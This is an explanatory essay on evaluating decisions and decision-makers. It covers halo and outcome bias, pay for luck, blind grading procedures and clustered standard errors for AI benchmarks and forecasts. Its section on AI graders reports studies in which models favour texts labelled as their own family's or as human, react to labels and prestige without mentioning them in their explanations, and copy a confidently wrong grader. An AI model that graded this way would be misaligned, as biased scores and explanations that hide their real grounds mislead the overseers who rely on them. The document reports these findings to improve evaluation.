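The term comes from the psychologist Edward Thorndike. Thorndike (1920) examined a US Army plan under which officers rated their subordinates separately for physical qualities, intelligence, leadership and character. The officers had emphatic instructions to judge each quality independently. *Procedures in employment psychology*, an older textbook, gives the correlations he found in one officer's ratings of 137 aviation cadets, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Ratings of intelligence correlated 0.58 with leadership, 0.64 with character and 0.51 with physique.

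Intelligent cadets may well have made better leaders, but they probably weren't so much fitter as well. Thorndike concluded that raters formed a general feeling about each man, which influenced every mark they gave him. Four such marks may therefore provide little more evidence than a single overall opinion.

In business the general impression often comes from financial results. Staw (1975), in *Attribution of the "Causes" of Performance*, asked small groups to estimate a company's future sales and earnings from its accounts. He then told each group, at random, that it had done well or badly. Members who believed they had done well described their group as more cohesive, more motivated and better at communicating than members who believed they had done badly did. If being told the result changes how people remember a meeting that has just ended, a manager's account of why a merger worked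 three years ago is weak evidence about how the board reached the decision.

Rosenzweig (2007) applied this to business writing in *The Halo Effect*. One example is the network equipment maker Cisco, whose shares fell from about $80 in March 2000 to about $14 a year later. While the shares were rising, journalists praised its attention to customers and its skill at absorbing the companies it bought. After the fall, they described it as arrogant towards customers and undisciplined in its acquisitions. The company can't have changed that much in a year. The same problem affects any study that identifies the habits of successful companies by asking people who already know which companies succeeded.

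Brown and Perry (1994) tried to correct for the effect of financial results on reputation in *Removing the Financial Performance Halo From Fortune's "Most Admired" Companies*. Fortune magazine asks executives and analysts to rate companies on eight attributes, including the quality of management. Brown and Perry predicted each company's rating from its financial results and kept only the difference between the actual rating and the prediction. If a company scores 7.5 for management and its profits, growth and size predict 7.1, the corrected score is 0.4. This probably removes too much, because good management also raises profits, so part of the rating that the results predict is deserved. Hiding the results from the raters would avoid the problem, but that isn't possible with famous companies.

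### Credit and pay for luck

Observers also tend to credit leaders with results regardless of how much influence the leaders had. Meindl, Ehrlich and Dukerich (1985), in *The Romance of Leadership*, studied Wall Street Journal coverage of 34 companies between 1972 and 1982 and found more emphasis on leadership when performance was good. In their experiments, readers held a company's leader more responsible for large changes in performance than for small ones, whether the change was good or bad. But a large change is no more likely than a small one to be the leader's doing, since a war or a boom can also cause large changes.

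Credit for lucky outcomes affects executives' pay. In *Are CEOs Rewarded for Luck?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2001) looked at changes in performance that executives could not have caused. One of their tests covered 51 large American oil companies from 1977 to 1994. The world price of oil drove much of these companies' profits, and no single chief executive controlled it. Pay rose about as much for a dollar of profit from such luck as for a dollar from any source. Boards paid less for luck when large shareholders sat on them, by roughly a quarter to a third for each one.

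The argument about hidden information is a weak defence of this, because a board can look up the price of oil. A better defence is that high oil prices may also raise what rival companies would offer the executive. That could justify the pay, but pay would then be a poor measure of how well the executive decides. Before grading, an evaluator should remove the effect of any luck that everyone can see, for example by comparing each oil company with the others in the same year.

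### When an AI made the decision or gives the grade

People also grade a decision differently when they know that an AI made it, and the effect depends on the decision. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. The teachers could easily work out the fair mark from a list showing which of the student's five answers were correct. It was 8 for some teachers, which made the proposed mark too harsh, and 2 for others, which made it too generous. The study also randomly varied whether teachers read that a colleague or an AI had proposed the 5.

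When the proposal was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague ended up 1.39 points from the fair mark on average, compared with 1.59 points for those who thought it came from an AI. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimate that the AI label added 0.30 points to this gap, or 22% of the gap under the human label. When the proposal was too generous, the label made no significant difference. The interval runs from −0.63 to 0.41, so these cases alone don't rule out an equally large effect, although a combined analysis found a significant difference between the harsh and generous cases.

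The researchers attribute the result largely to beliefs about the AI's competence. That explanation is less certain than the result itself, because the teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague in both cases and gave those ratings only after choosing a mark. Whatever the explanation, if loan officers review an AI's decisions in the same way, they will let more of its unjustified refusals stand than they would a colleague's, and its record will look better than it should.

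An organisation could use AI graders instead, but they also react to names. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) asked 556 people and 13 AI models to choose between passages from a book by the French writer Raymond Queneau and versions by GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model. Some saw no labels, some saw correct labels and some saw swapped labels.

| Share choosing the AI's version | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
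|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% |
| AI models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% |

Moving the "human" label from one text to the other changed people's choices by 13.7 percentage points and AI models' choices by 34.3. The models were from the first half of 2025, and the task was judging literary style, where there is no right answer to limit the label's effect.

Newer models show smaller average effects. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) asked three current models to rate the writing in four of his own documents on a ten-point scale, changing only the filename. The average effects were mostly 0.1 to 0.2 points, but the effect varied widely between documents. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, a filename that named Claude instead of a rival lowered one document's score by 0.56 points and raised another's by 0.75. An evaluator who measured only the average would conclude that the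 filename hardly mattered and miss the errors in individual grades.

Hiding the label does not remove all favouritism. Popov also had the three models rate 90 AI-written texts. Even without labels, Gemini 4 Argon rated texts from its own family 0.55 points higher than expected from its usual generosity and the texts' overall quality. GPT-6.1 Sol rated its own family 0.34 points higher than expected, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 rated its own 0.28 points lower. A grader built on the same model as one of the deciders is therefore a poor choice.

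Prestige also affects AI graders. In *Prestige over merit* (2025), an experiment with over 1,000 economics papers, models rated the same papers higher under the names of leading male authors and elite institutions than without names. A grader's explanations do not reliably reveal this bias. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), models preferred answers labelled as an expert's to those labelled as human, but never mentioned the label in their explanations. Models that reason before they answer seem to resist such cues better, according to *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), but all three of Popov's models were far newer and still reacted to filenames.

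There is less evidence on whether AI graders show outcome bias. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) comes closest. In 256 invented office tasks, an AI agent had used the better of two tools, which had a recorded success rate of 80 to 93%, compared with 50 to 70% for the other. The researcher assigned each run a success or a chance failure, and a model wrote a lesson from it. A new session of the same model then read the lesson and the full record of both tools before choosing a tool for the next run. After a chance failure, the new session chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% when it read an irrelevant note instead of the lesson.

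Part of this may be reasonable. The effect was 18.1 points in tasks whose records did not specify that failures were independent, so one failure might be a sign of a new fault, and 4.2 points in tasks whose records ruled this out. Most of it came from six of the eleven models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7, and it was small in the others, such as Claude Opus 5.5. A lucky success with the worse tool had almost no effect. When Nakayashiki told the lesson writers to judge the decision only by what was known before the outcome, the 11.6% fell to 7.5%, so an instruction alone does not solve the problem.

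A related error is hindsight bias, in which knowing an outcome makes it seem more predictable than it was. Nakayashiki cites a 2024 study by Almeida and others that found much larger hindsight effects in language models' judgements of legal responsibility than in people's. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) cites another study, by Matsuura and others, in which models changed their judgements of clinical cases after seeing how the cases ended. Keeping outcomes from AI graders is safer than asking them to ignore what they have read.

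### A blind grading procedure

The procedure starts at the time of the decision, when the decider writes down the options, the information available, the reasons for the choice and a probability for each important result, and someone stores a dated copy. For an AI system, the copy should include its instructions and every document it received. The evaluator can later use the probabilities to calculate a Brier score. For older decisions, the evaluator has to rebuild the record from dated papers, because later accounts are unreliable, as Staw's groups showed.

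Someone who will not be grading then prepares the files, removing names, job titles, filenames, earlier grades and anything that reveals the outcome. Earlier grades are removed because graders stay close to them, as the Greek teachers did. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) cites a similar finding for AI graders. Ideally the preparer doesn't know the outcomes either, because someone who knows that a patient died may give the 8% risk more space in the summary.

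The files should share one format and be similar in length, because an AI may write longer and more polished reasons than a busy expert. *ValueBlindBench* (2026), which tests AI graders on investment reasoning before the returns are known, warns that such graders reward long and confident arguments whether or not the judgement is sound. Stated reasons may also differ from the real ones, so it is worth checking the grades against outcomes at the end.

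At least two graders should mark every file separately. They can limit the halo effect by marking one quality across all the files before starting the next, for example the use of evidence and then the choice of options. The evaluator can also test how well the blinding works by giving some graders a few labelled files and others the same files with the labels swapped. If the marks change with the labels, the graders would also be likely to favour a name they guessed.

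The next task is to measure agreement. Suppose two graders each mark 100 decisions as sound or unsound. Both mark 60 as sound and 15 as unsound. The first marks another 15 as sound that the second rejects, and the second marks 10 as sound that the first rejects. They agree on 75%, but some of that would happen by chance. The first grader marks 75% as sound and the second 70%, so if they marked at random at those rates, they would agree on 0.75 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.30 = 60%. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most there could be:

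κ = (0.75 − 0.60)/(1 − 0.60) = 0.375

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, so these graders don't share a clear idea of a sound decision. The evaluator should discuss the criteria with them, using practice files, and then have new graders mark the real files. If agreement stays low, the grades aren't worth reporting. *ValueBlindBench* withholds its ranking of systems when the graders fail its checks.

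High agreement doesn't prove that the grades are right, particularly when the graders are AI systems. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested three general language models on 84 cases in which a specialised grading model was confidently wrong. They repeated its wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts (96%), whereas their usual habits would have produced about 50%. A panel should therefore include people as well as AI graders from different developers, and the evaluator should report their agreement separately. Even careful experts will disagree about the right answer in some cases.

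The evaluator should reveal the outcomes only after the grades are final. If a decision with a high grade failed, the graders can look for information that the decider had but the file didn't include. If they find any, they should add a second grade, explain the change, and keep the first grade on record. Otherwise, the failure should change their opinion no more than Bayes' rule allows.

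## Counting how many independent cases a record contains

The standard errors in the worked comparison are too small if groups of cases share a cause, and the evaluator can estimate by how much.

A cluster is a group of cases whose results tend to move together. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how similar the results within a cluster are. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical.

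### The design effect

Take one cluster of m results, each with variance σ². The variance of their sum is the m separate variances plus the covariance of each result with each of the others. There are m(m − 1) of these covariances, all equal to ρσ², so the variance of the sum is

mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

With independent results, only mσ² would remain. The factor in brackets is the design effect, which the survey statistician Leslie Kish set out in a 1965 textbook. It is the same for a record made up of many clusters of size m, as long as the clusters are independent of each other. The variance of the success rate grows by the design effect, and its standard error grows by the square root. A record of n cases therefore carries as much information as a smaller number of independent ones:

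effective number of cases = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

A record of n cases in clusters of m is equivalent to n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent cases, where ρ is the correlation between cases in the same cluster. If ρ is 0, this is n. If ρ is 1, it is n/m, the number of clusters, so forty shares that all rose in one boom count as one case. For values of ρ in between, each case added to the same clusters contributes less than the one before. G clusters never amount to more than G/ρ independent cases, however large they become.

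Even a small ρ can make the usual standard error far too low when clusters are large (MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb 2022, *Cluster-Robust Inference*). *A Practitioner's Guide to Cluster-Robust Inference* (Cameron and Miller 2015) gives an example from the economist Brent Moulton, who used the earnings of 18,946 American workers, about 387 per state. The correlation between workers in the same state was only 0.032. For anything that differs only from state to state, such as a state law, the design effect was still 13.3, and the correct standard error was 3.7 times the usual one.

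### The worked comparison, corrected

Suppose the AI made its 2,000 decisions in 20 monthly batches of 100, and conditions in each month affected all of that month's cases, with ρ = 0.1. The experts' results are also clustered, because some experts are better than others. Each of the 25 experts made 40 decisions, with ρ = 0.02.

| | Decisions | Clusters | Design effect | Effective number | Standard error |
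|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | 2,000 | 20 months of 100 | 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9 | 183 | 3.44 points |
| Panel of 25 experts | 1,000 | 25 experts, 40 each | 1 + 39 × 0.02 = 1.78 | 562 | 2.03 points |
| Gap of 4 points | | | | | 4.00 points |

The AI made twice as many decisions as the experts, but its record contains only a third as much information. Allowing for dependence between cases raises the standard error of the gap from 1.84 to 4.0 points and lowers z from 2.17 to 1.0. The best single estimate of the gap is still 4 points in the AI's favour, with a 95% interval from −3.8 to 11.8 points. Two equally skilled deciders would show a gap at least this large about 32% of the time. The AI may still be better, but a board could no longer fairly conclude that from this record.

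Collecting more AI decisions would make the result barely significant at best, because the experts' standard error would limit z to 1.98 even if the evaluator knew the AI's success rate exactly. With four times as many months and four times as many experts, a 4-point gap would have a z of 2.0.

How the decisions are spread across batches matters more than the number of decisions. The next table shows the same 2,000 AI decisions divided among more batches, with ρ still at 0.1.

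| Batches | Decisions in each | Effective number | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 183 | 3.44 points |
| 40 | 50 | 339 | 2.53 points |
| 200 | 10 | 1,053 | 1.44 points |
| 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 1.04 points |

With unlimited decisions in each of the original 20 months, the standard error would fall only to 3.30 points.

An organisation that only cares about its present 25 experts could leave their design effect out of this calculation, since it isn't using them to learn about other experts, but that would raise z only to 1.1. The calculation also assumes that the experts' cases came from different months from the AI's. If they had come from the same months, a bad month would have lowered both success rates, and the uncertainty in the gap between them would be less than 4.0 points.

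### Finding the clusters

Analysts will miss clusters they don't think to look for. MacKinnon and colleagues advise researchers to begin by asking how cases could come to resemble each other, and whether cases in different groups are independent. For business decisions, likely sources of resemblance include a shared month, customer, branch or data supplier.

If the clusters are too narrow, the standard error will still be too small. Cameron and Miller give the example of data on US states over several years. All of California's years belong in one cluster, because whatever made California unusual in 2009 probably affected it in 2010 too. Similarly, if a downturn lasts several months, the AI's monthly batches are not independent, and there are fewer than 20 clusters.

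Cases can also seem clustered when they are not. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, grouped the 500 problems of a mathematics test by subject and difficulty. Results within these groups had a ρ of 0.40, and the design effect predicted fairly well how much scores would vary if each new test drew its problems from only some of the groups. But when every new test had the same mixture of subjects and difficulties, the ordinary standard error was large enough. Case types are therefore not clusters if future cases will arrive in the same known mixture, but months are clusters because nobody can choose next year's mixture of good and bad months.

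### Estimating ρ and the standard error

For results marked right or wrong, ρ is the share of the variance that lies between clusters. If the AI is right 68% of the time on average, a ρ of 0.1 means that its underlying success rate varies from month to month with a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points, which is √(0.1 × 0.68 × 0.32).

To estimate ρ, the evaluator calculates the success rate in each month and the standard deviation of those 20 rates. Suppose the standard deviation is 15.4 points. If the cases were independent, monthly rates based on 100 decisions would still vary by chance, with a standard deviation of √(0.68 × 0.32/100), or 4.66 points. The ratio of the two variances, (15.4/4.66)², is the design effect, 10.9, so ρ is (10.9 − 1)/99 = 0.1.

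Clusters usually differ in size, and large ones increase the error more than small ones reduce it. Cameron and Miller's approximation replaces m − 1 with the average cluster size minus 1, plus the variance of the sizes divided by their average. If the AI's batches averaged 100 decisions with a standard deviation of 50, the design effect would be 1 + 0.1 × (99 + 25) = 13.4.

A cluster-robust standard error doesn't use ρ. The evaluator subtracts the overall success rate from every result, adds up these deviations within each cluster and squares each total. The evaluator then adds the squares, takes the square root and divides it by n to get the standard error. The deviations in a cluster mostly cancel if the results are unrelated, but add up to a large total if the results move together. With clusters of equal size, the standard error is almost the same as the standard deviation of the cluster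 rates divided by the square root of the number of clusters. For the AI, that is 15.4/√20 = 3.44 points, as before. The method requires the clusters to be independent of each other, but it doesn't require every pair of cases in a cluster to be equally alike.

Another option is to resample whole clusters. The evaluator draws 20 months at random from the 20, with replacement, keeps all 100 decisions from each month drawn, and calculates the success rate. The evaluator repeats this thousands of times, and the standard deviation of the resulting rates is the standard error. For the gap, the evaluator would also draw 25 experts each time and subtract their rate. Resampling single decisions would ignore the grouping by month and produce the original standard error of 1.04 points.

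### What clustering does to AI tests

Social scientists had used clustered standard errors for decades before Evan Miller of Anthropic (not Cameron's co-author Douglas Miller) recommended them in 2024 for testing AI models. Later papers on testing these models generally start from his recommendation. He calculated standard errors with and without clustering for three tests. Dividing the clustered error by the unclustered one and squaring the result gives the design effect.

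| Test | Questions | Clusters | Ratio of standard errors | Design effect | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 passages | 3.05 | 9.3 | about 1,000 |
| MGSM (maths in ten languages) | 2,500 | 250 problems | 1.88 | 3.5 | about 700 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 1.10 | 1.2 | about 2,900 |

DROP has by far the most questions, but RACE-H contains nearly three times as much information. Miller suggests reporting the number of clusters next to the number of questions with every score.

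The *evalci* package resamples whole clusters, including repeated answers to the same question. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) compares many models at once by giving each cluster its own random shift up or down. Its results match those of Miller's formula when all the clusters vary to the same degree.

Some newer tests are far more clustered than Miller's. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) tests whether AI models can recommend maintenance for industrial equipment, using about 45 questions made from each of its rules. Averaged over 30 models, ρ was 0.896. The design effect was about 40, which left the equivalent of 127 to 133 independent questions. For a model scoring 75%, accounting for the clustering widened the 95% margin of error from ±1.2 points to ±7.5. *DiagnosticIQ* concludes that the test can't separate Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini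 3.1, whose scores were within a point of each other. All three answered the same questions, so comparing them question by question would probably give a smaller margin, but a one-point difference would still be detectable only if their results on individual questions agreed very closely.

Qiu tested whether the design effect predicts how much scores vary when someone draws a new test. One experiment used GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems in which each template produces many variants. The standard deviation of a model's score across draws was 2.7 points when 100 problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from 10. With only 10 templates, two models could therefore differ by 10 points through luck alone. The ρ within templates was about 0.74, so a model that solved one variant usually solved the others.

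On SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI systems try to fix real software, ρ within each software project was only about 0.04, and part of that came from some projects having harder tasks than others. Evaluators have no standard value of ρ to look up, and ρ can differ between systems on the same test. Across 129 systems on SWE-bench Verified, most values were between 0.007 and 0.073.

The simple formula was also somewhat off because it didn't account for the small pool of templates. It predicted that scores would vary 2.8 times as much with 10 templates as with 100, but the measured ratio was 3.52. A draw of 100 templates used up much of the pool, so one draw could not differ much from the next. When Qiu corrected for this, the predicted ratio rose to 3.49.

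### When there are too few clusters

A cluster-robust standard error is accurate only when it averages over many clusters because, as Cameron and Miller explain, the squared total from any one cluster is a very poor estimate of that cluster's variance. They say that "few" can mean fewer than 20 clusters or fewer than 50, depending on the situation, and in a later talk, *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), they warn that the problem can appear even with many clusters. The worked comparison has 20 months and 25 experts, so its standard error of 4.0 points may itself be too low. If monthly success rates follow a bell curve, 20 months of data are consistent with a true design effect anywhere from about 6 to 23.

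The method fails when there is only one cluster. The deviations from the average always add up to zero, so the standard error is zero too. A fund manager's record of forty winners from one boom would therefore appear perfectly precise. Resampling doesn't help, because every draw is the same boom.

Qiu measured how often 95% intervals contained the true score, which should be 95% of the time. With 10 templates, the ordinary interval contained it 51% of the time, and resampling whole templates raised this to 85%. On SWE-bench Verified, intervals made by resampling whole projects contained the true score 53% of the time when the tasks came from two projects and 0% when they came from one.

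One remedy is to leave out each cluster in turn and see how much the result changes. MacKinnon and colleagues describe this as typically the most reliable of the standard formulas, though sometimes too cautious. In most cases they also recommend the wild cluster bootstrap, which simulates new data by randomly flipping the sign of all the deviations in a cluster together. But according to *Randomization Inference* (2024), with a small number of clusters, the known proof that this works requires the clusters to be rather similar. A test based on flipping signs also can't produce a two-sided result significant at 0.05 with only five clusters, because there are just 2⁵ = 32 combinations of signs and the smallest possible p-value is 2/32, or about 0.06.

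Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, reply to Miller that clustered standard errors are unsafe for small AI tests. They simulated tests with 3 to 100 questions and found that the clustered intervals were too narrow. A Bayesian method did better. It assumes that each cluster has its own success rate, which varies around the overall rate, and estimates which overall rates are plausible given the results. Their main comparison favoured this method, because they generated the data from the same statistical model that it assumes. When they simulated AI models that were better or worse than the method assumed, it generally still did at least as well as the usual intervals.

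Otherwise the missing information has to come from outside the record. Qiu estimated ρ from other questions, or from other systems' results on the same test, and used it to widen the ordinary interval. The widened intervals contained the true score 93 to 98% of the time, even where resampling had failed. Qiu recommends at least 15 clusters for such an estimate. An organisation could estimate ρ from an earlier AI system's decisions on the same kind of case, though the new system's ρ may differ.

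If no such data exist, the evaluator can still calculate how large ρ would have to be to change the conclusion. In the worked comparison, if the experts' standard error stays at its original 1.52 points, a ρ of 0.007 in the AI's monthly batches would be enough to push z below 1.96. Almost any shared monthly influence could produce a correlation that small, so the original finding was unreliable.

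### Question weights at Metaculus

Forecasting contests often ask several related questions. In 2024 Metaculus asked, separately for each of 15 countries, whether the country would confirm cases of a type of mpox by the end of the year. Many of the answers depended on whether the disease spread, so Metaculus reasoned that the group should count as more than one question but fewer than 15.

It proposed a simple rule for groups of logically related questions, such as whether a number will exceed 0, 1 or 2. Each question in a group of N gets a weight of

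log₂(N + 1)/(N + 1)

For a group of three questions, log₂(4) is 2, so each question has a weight of 2/4 = 0.5 and the group counts as 1.5 questions. Under the same rule, each of the 15 mpox questions has a weight of 4/16 = 0.25, so the group counts as 3.75 questions.

The total weight is analogous to the effective number of cases, so we can find the ρ that the rule implies by setting N/[1 + (N − 1)ρ] equal to the total weight. This gives ρ = (1/w − 1)/(N − 1), where w is the weight of each question.

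| Questions in the group | Weight of each | Total weight | Implied ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.53 | 1.06 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.40 | 2.41 | 0.30 |
| 15 | 0.25 | 3.75 | 0.21 |
| 64 | 0.09 | 5.93 | 0.16 |

The implied correlation depends only on the size of the group. Two questions about mpox in neighbouring countries would have a ρ of 0.89, and adding 13 more countries would cut it to 0.21. Large groups may well be more varied than small ones, but the rule is a convention for limiting their influence and doesn't estimate how alike their results are. Metaculus acknowledges that the weights are subjective and don't capture all the relationships between questions, but argues that they are much better than counting every question as independent. A fixed convention also prevents anyone from adjusting the weights after seeing who won.

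Metaculus counted a repeated question as 1 the first time it appeared, 1/2 the second, 1/3 the third and so on. Its staff used their judgement to weight questions that were merely similar. About 60% of the questions in its contest for AI forecasting bots had weights between 0.4 and 0.6.

Unequal weights also change the average score, whereas the design effect only widens the error margin. In the September 2024 standings, weighting moved the bot mf-bot-1 from 13th to 6th. It had done badly on three questions about geomagnetic storms, which together counted as only 1.5 questions after weighting. Another bot, RyansAGI, fell from 18th to 36th, although it had answered more than 100 questions. If a reasonable change in the weights can move a bot by 18 places, luck has a large effect on the ranking under either set of weights.

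For significance tests, Metaculus divides the weighted standard deviation by the square root of the total weight rather than of the number of questions. It also tried resampling, and the results show how unreliable small records can be. For one bot with a total weight of 5, resampling put the average score between −4 and 10, while the weighted test put it between −115 and 130. Metaculus chose the weighted test as its standard.

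### Presidential elections

Forecasts of US presidential elections are a hard case because many results arrive together and then nothing happens for four years. Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, ask how much the state results add. If a forecaster predicts N states in each of T elections, and errors within an election have correlation ρ, the variance of the forecaster's success rate is

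σ²(1 − ρ)/(NT) + σ²ρ/T

This is the design effect again, split into two parts. Adding states reduces the first part, but only adding elections reduces the second. If ρ were 0.3, the results in 50 states and Washington, DC would be equivalent to about 3.2 independent cases. Predicting 3,000 counties instead would raise this only to 3.3. Grimmer and colleagues expect counties to be even more alike than states, since the same polling error affects neighbouring counties. Many states also provide little evidence because everyone knows in advance who will win them.

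They then calculate how long a good forecaster would take to stand out from a pundit who tosses a coin. The forecasting site FiveThirtyEight favoured the winner in three of the four previous elections. A forecaster with that 75% success rate would need 24 elections, or 96 years, to have a 95% chance of being ahead of the pundit. One who is right 95% of the time would need 6 elections, and one who is right 55% of the time would need 559.

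Telling two serious forecasts apart can take longer. Grimmer and colleagues simulated elections from FiveThirtyEight's 2020 model, which made its forecast perfect by construction, and counted how many elections it would take to distinguish that forecast from four others.

| Compared forecast | By error in electoral votes | By states called correctly | By Brier score for states |
|---|---|---|---|
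| The Cycle | 653 | 55 | 17 |
| The Economist | over 1,000 | 317 | 21 |
| PredictIt (a prediction market) | 44 | 23 | 22 |
| FiveThirtyEight's 2016 forecast | 39 | 27 | 14 |

State results do help when forecasters give probabilities that are scored with the Brier score, but 14 elections still take 56 years. The simulation also assumes that politics never changes, so the real waits would be longer. The longest waits are less worrying, however, because they arise when two forecasts of the same quantity perform almost equally well, so the choice between them matters little.

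The statistician Andrew Gelman, who helped to build The Economist's forecast, replied in *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* that counting only wins and losses ignores most of the evidence, because forecasters also predict the margin. Someone who guessed four margins at random, anywhere from a 20-point defeat to a 20-point victory, would call all four winners correctly once in 16 attempts, but would get all four margins within 2 points only about once in 10,000. In comments included in Gelman's reply, Elliott Morris of FiveThirtyEight pointed out that a coin-tosser wouldn't know that Wyoming votes Republican, and suggested a tougher baseline, such as how each state voted last time. The economist Rajiv Sethi suspected that anyone who bet on prediction markets using coin-toss forecasts would lose very large sums.

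Grimmer and colleagues answered that a forecaster who started in 1980 and was right 85% of the time couldn't be distinguished from the coin-tosser until 2028, and that a better-informed pundit would be even harder to beat. That calculation still counts only winners, so it doesn't address Gelman's objection. Gelman has the stronger case on whether forecasts beat coin tosses, but he agrees with Grimmer and colleagues that accuracy alone can't rank the reasonable forecasts. Margins give more information about each election, but they don't add elections, and a polling error can still affect every state's margin at once.

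The 2020 election shows how much the strength of the evidence depends on the estimate of that shared error. *The Polls and the U.S. Presidential Election in 2020 …. and 2024* (2023) found that FiveThirtyEight had underestimated Donald Trump's vote share in 47 of 51 contests, by 1.9 points on average. If the contests were independent, the overall error would be almost five standard errors from what an accurate forecast should produce. The article estimated the correlation between states from how often each pair had voted for the same candidate since 1976. Accounting for this correlation roughly doubled the standard error, as if there were about 12 independent contests instead of 51. That reduced the difference to 2.4 standard errors, with a p-value of 0.016.

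As the article makes clear, the doubling is only a rough guide because it is based on which candidates won, not on errors in the polls. If the 51 contests provided only as much information as eight or fewer independent ones, the result would no longer be significant. A number that low is plausible because a single nationwide polling problem would produce errors in the same direction in 47 places. The polls clearly underestimated Trump's support that year, but one election is weak evidence that the same method will do so again.

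Grimmer and colleagues advise against relying on forecasters' longer records in other areas, such as sport and races for Congress, to judge their presidential forecasts. Those records would give a more precise measure, but of a different skill, because a model that predicts hundreds of congressional races well may still do badly on the presidency.

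## Separating skill from luck in a leader's record

Someone choosing between an AI system and one particular expert wants to know how that expert will do on new cases. An outstanding past score probably overstates how well the expert will do, because people with outstanding scores tend to have been lucky as well as good. An evaluator can correct for this when many people have decided similar cases. The correction is much harder for chief executives and presidents, and researchers still disagree about how much of their records is their own doing.

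### Reliability and shrinkage

If luck strikes good and bad deciders alike, the variance of their scores (the square of the standard deviation) splits into two parts:

variance of observed scores = variance of skill + variance of luck

Reliability is the share of the observed variance in scores that comes from skill. It is 0 when scores differ only because of luck and 1 when they differ only because of skill.

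In the worked example, each of the 25 experts made 40 decisions, and on average they were right 64% of the time. Suppose their scores have a standard deviation of 10.1 percentage points, which is a variance of 102. Luck over 40 cases would produce a variance of about 56 by itself. That leaves 46 for skill, a standard deviation of 6.8 points, and the reliability is 46/102 = 0.45. The intraclass correlation of 0.02 assumed earlier for these experts gives the same answer, because with m cases each

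reliability = mρ / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

One expert was right in 30 of the 40 cases, or 75%. Shrinkage moves that score towards the panel's average and keeps only the reliable part of the difference:

best estimate = 64 + 0.45 × (75 − 64) = 69%

This expert's raw score of 75% is 7 points above the AI's 68%, but the best estimate of the expert's true rate is only about 1 point above it. If skill follows a bell curve, there is a 95% chance that the true rate lies between 59% and 79%. A score of 75% is also unremarkable in a panel of 25 experts, because if all of them were equally able, the highest score would still be about 79% on average.

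More cases reduce the correction, but slowly.

| Cases decided | Reliability | Best estimate for someone who was right 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.29 | 67.2% |
| 40 | 0.45 | 68.9% |
| 100 | 0.67 | 71.4% |
| 200 | 0.80 | 72.8% |
| 400 | 0.89 | 73.8% |

Shrinkage can also change a ranking. An expert who was right in nine cases out of ten has a reliability of only 0.17 and a best estimate of 68.4%, slightly below the estimate for the colleague who was right in 30 out of 40.

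The result depends on which group's average the evaluator uses. If the expert belongs to a group of senior specialists who are right 70% of the time, the expert's score should move towards 70% rather than 64%. The evaluator should choose the group before looking at the scores. The AI's 68% also needs shrinking if someone picked that system because it did best among several.

### Skill and shared events can look the same

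The correlation between one expert's results (ρ) creates a design effect, which reduces the effective number of cases for measuring the whole panel. The same correlation is evidence of skill when we judge a single expert. If ρ were zero, all the experts would be equally able, and their past scores would not help predict their future results.

But ρ measures only how alike the results are, whatever the reason. Suppose each expert worked at a different branch, and half of the 46 came from how easy or difficult conditions were at the branches. The reliability would then be 0.22 instead of 0.45, and the best estimate for the expert with 75% would be 66.5%. Collecting more cases from the same branches could never raise the reliability above 0.5. In the extreme case of the AI's monthly batches, results within a month were alike because of that month's conditions, so the ρ of 0.1 contains no information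 about skill.

To tell the two apart, an evaluator must observe the same experts under different conditions. If the experts decide another 40 cases each at new branches, the correlation between their old and new scores estimates reliability directly. A correlation near 0.45 would mean that the likeness came from skill, and one near 0.22 would mean that about half of it came from the branches. With only 25 experts, the correlation would be imprecise.

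### Superforecasters from one year to the next

Forecasting tournaments come close to this test, since each year brings new questions. The best evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that competed in tournaments sponsored by US intelligence agencies. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) describes how the project chose its superforecasters. A season lasted about nine months and had over 100 questions. The usual method is to start with thousands of forecasters and keep the top 2%. Researchers generally adjust the scores for difficulty, for example by comparing each forecaster with everyone else on the same question, so that people don't look skilled because they answered easy questions.

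Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), which discusses a book on the project by its co-leader Philip Tetlock, reports a correlation of 0.65 between the forecasters' accuracy in one year and their accuracy in the next. A forecaster two standard deviations better than average in one year should therefore be about 1.3 standard deviations better in the next. Luck alone would give a correlation of zero, and 0.65 is high for predictions about world politics.

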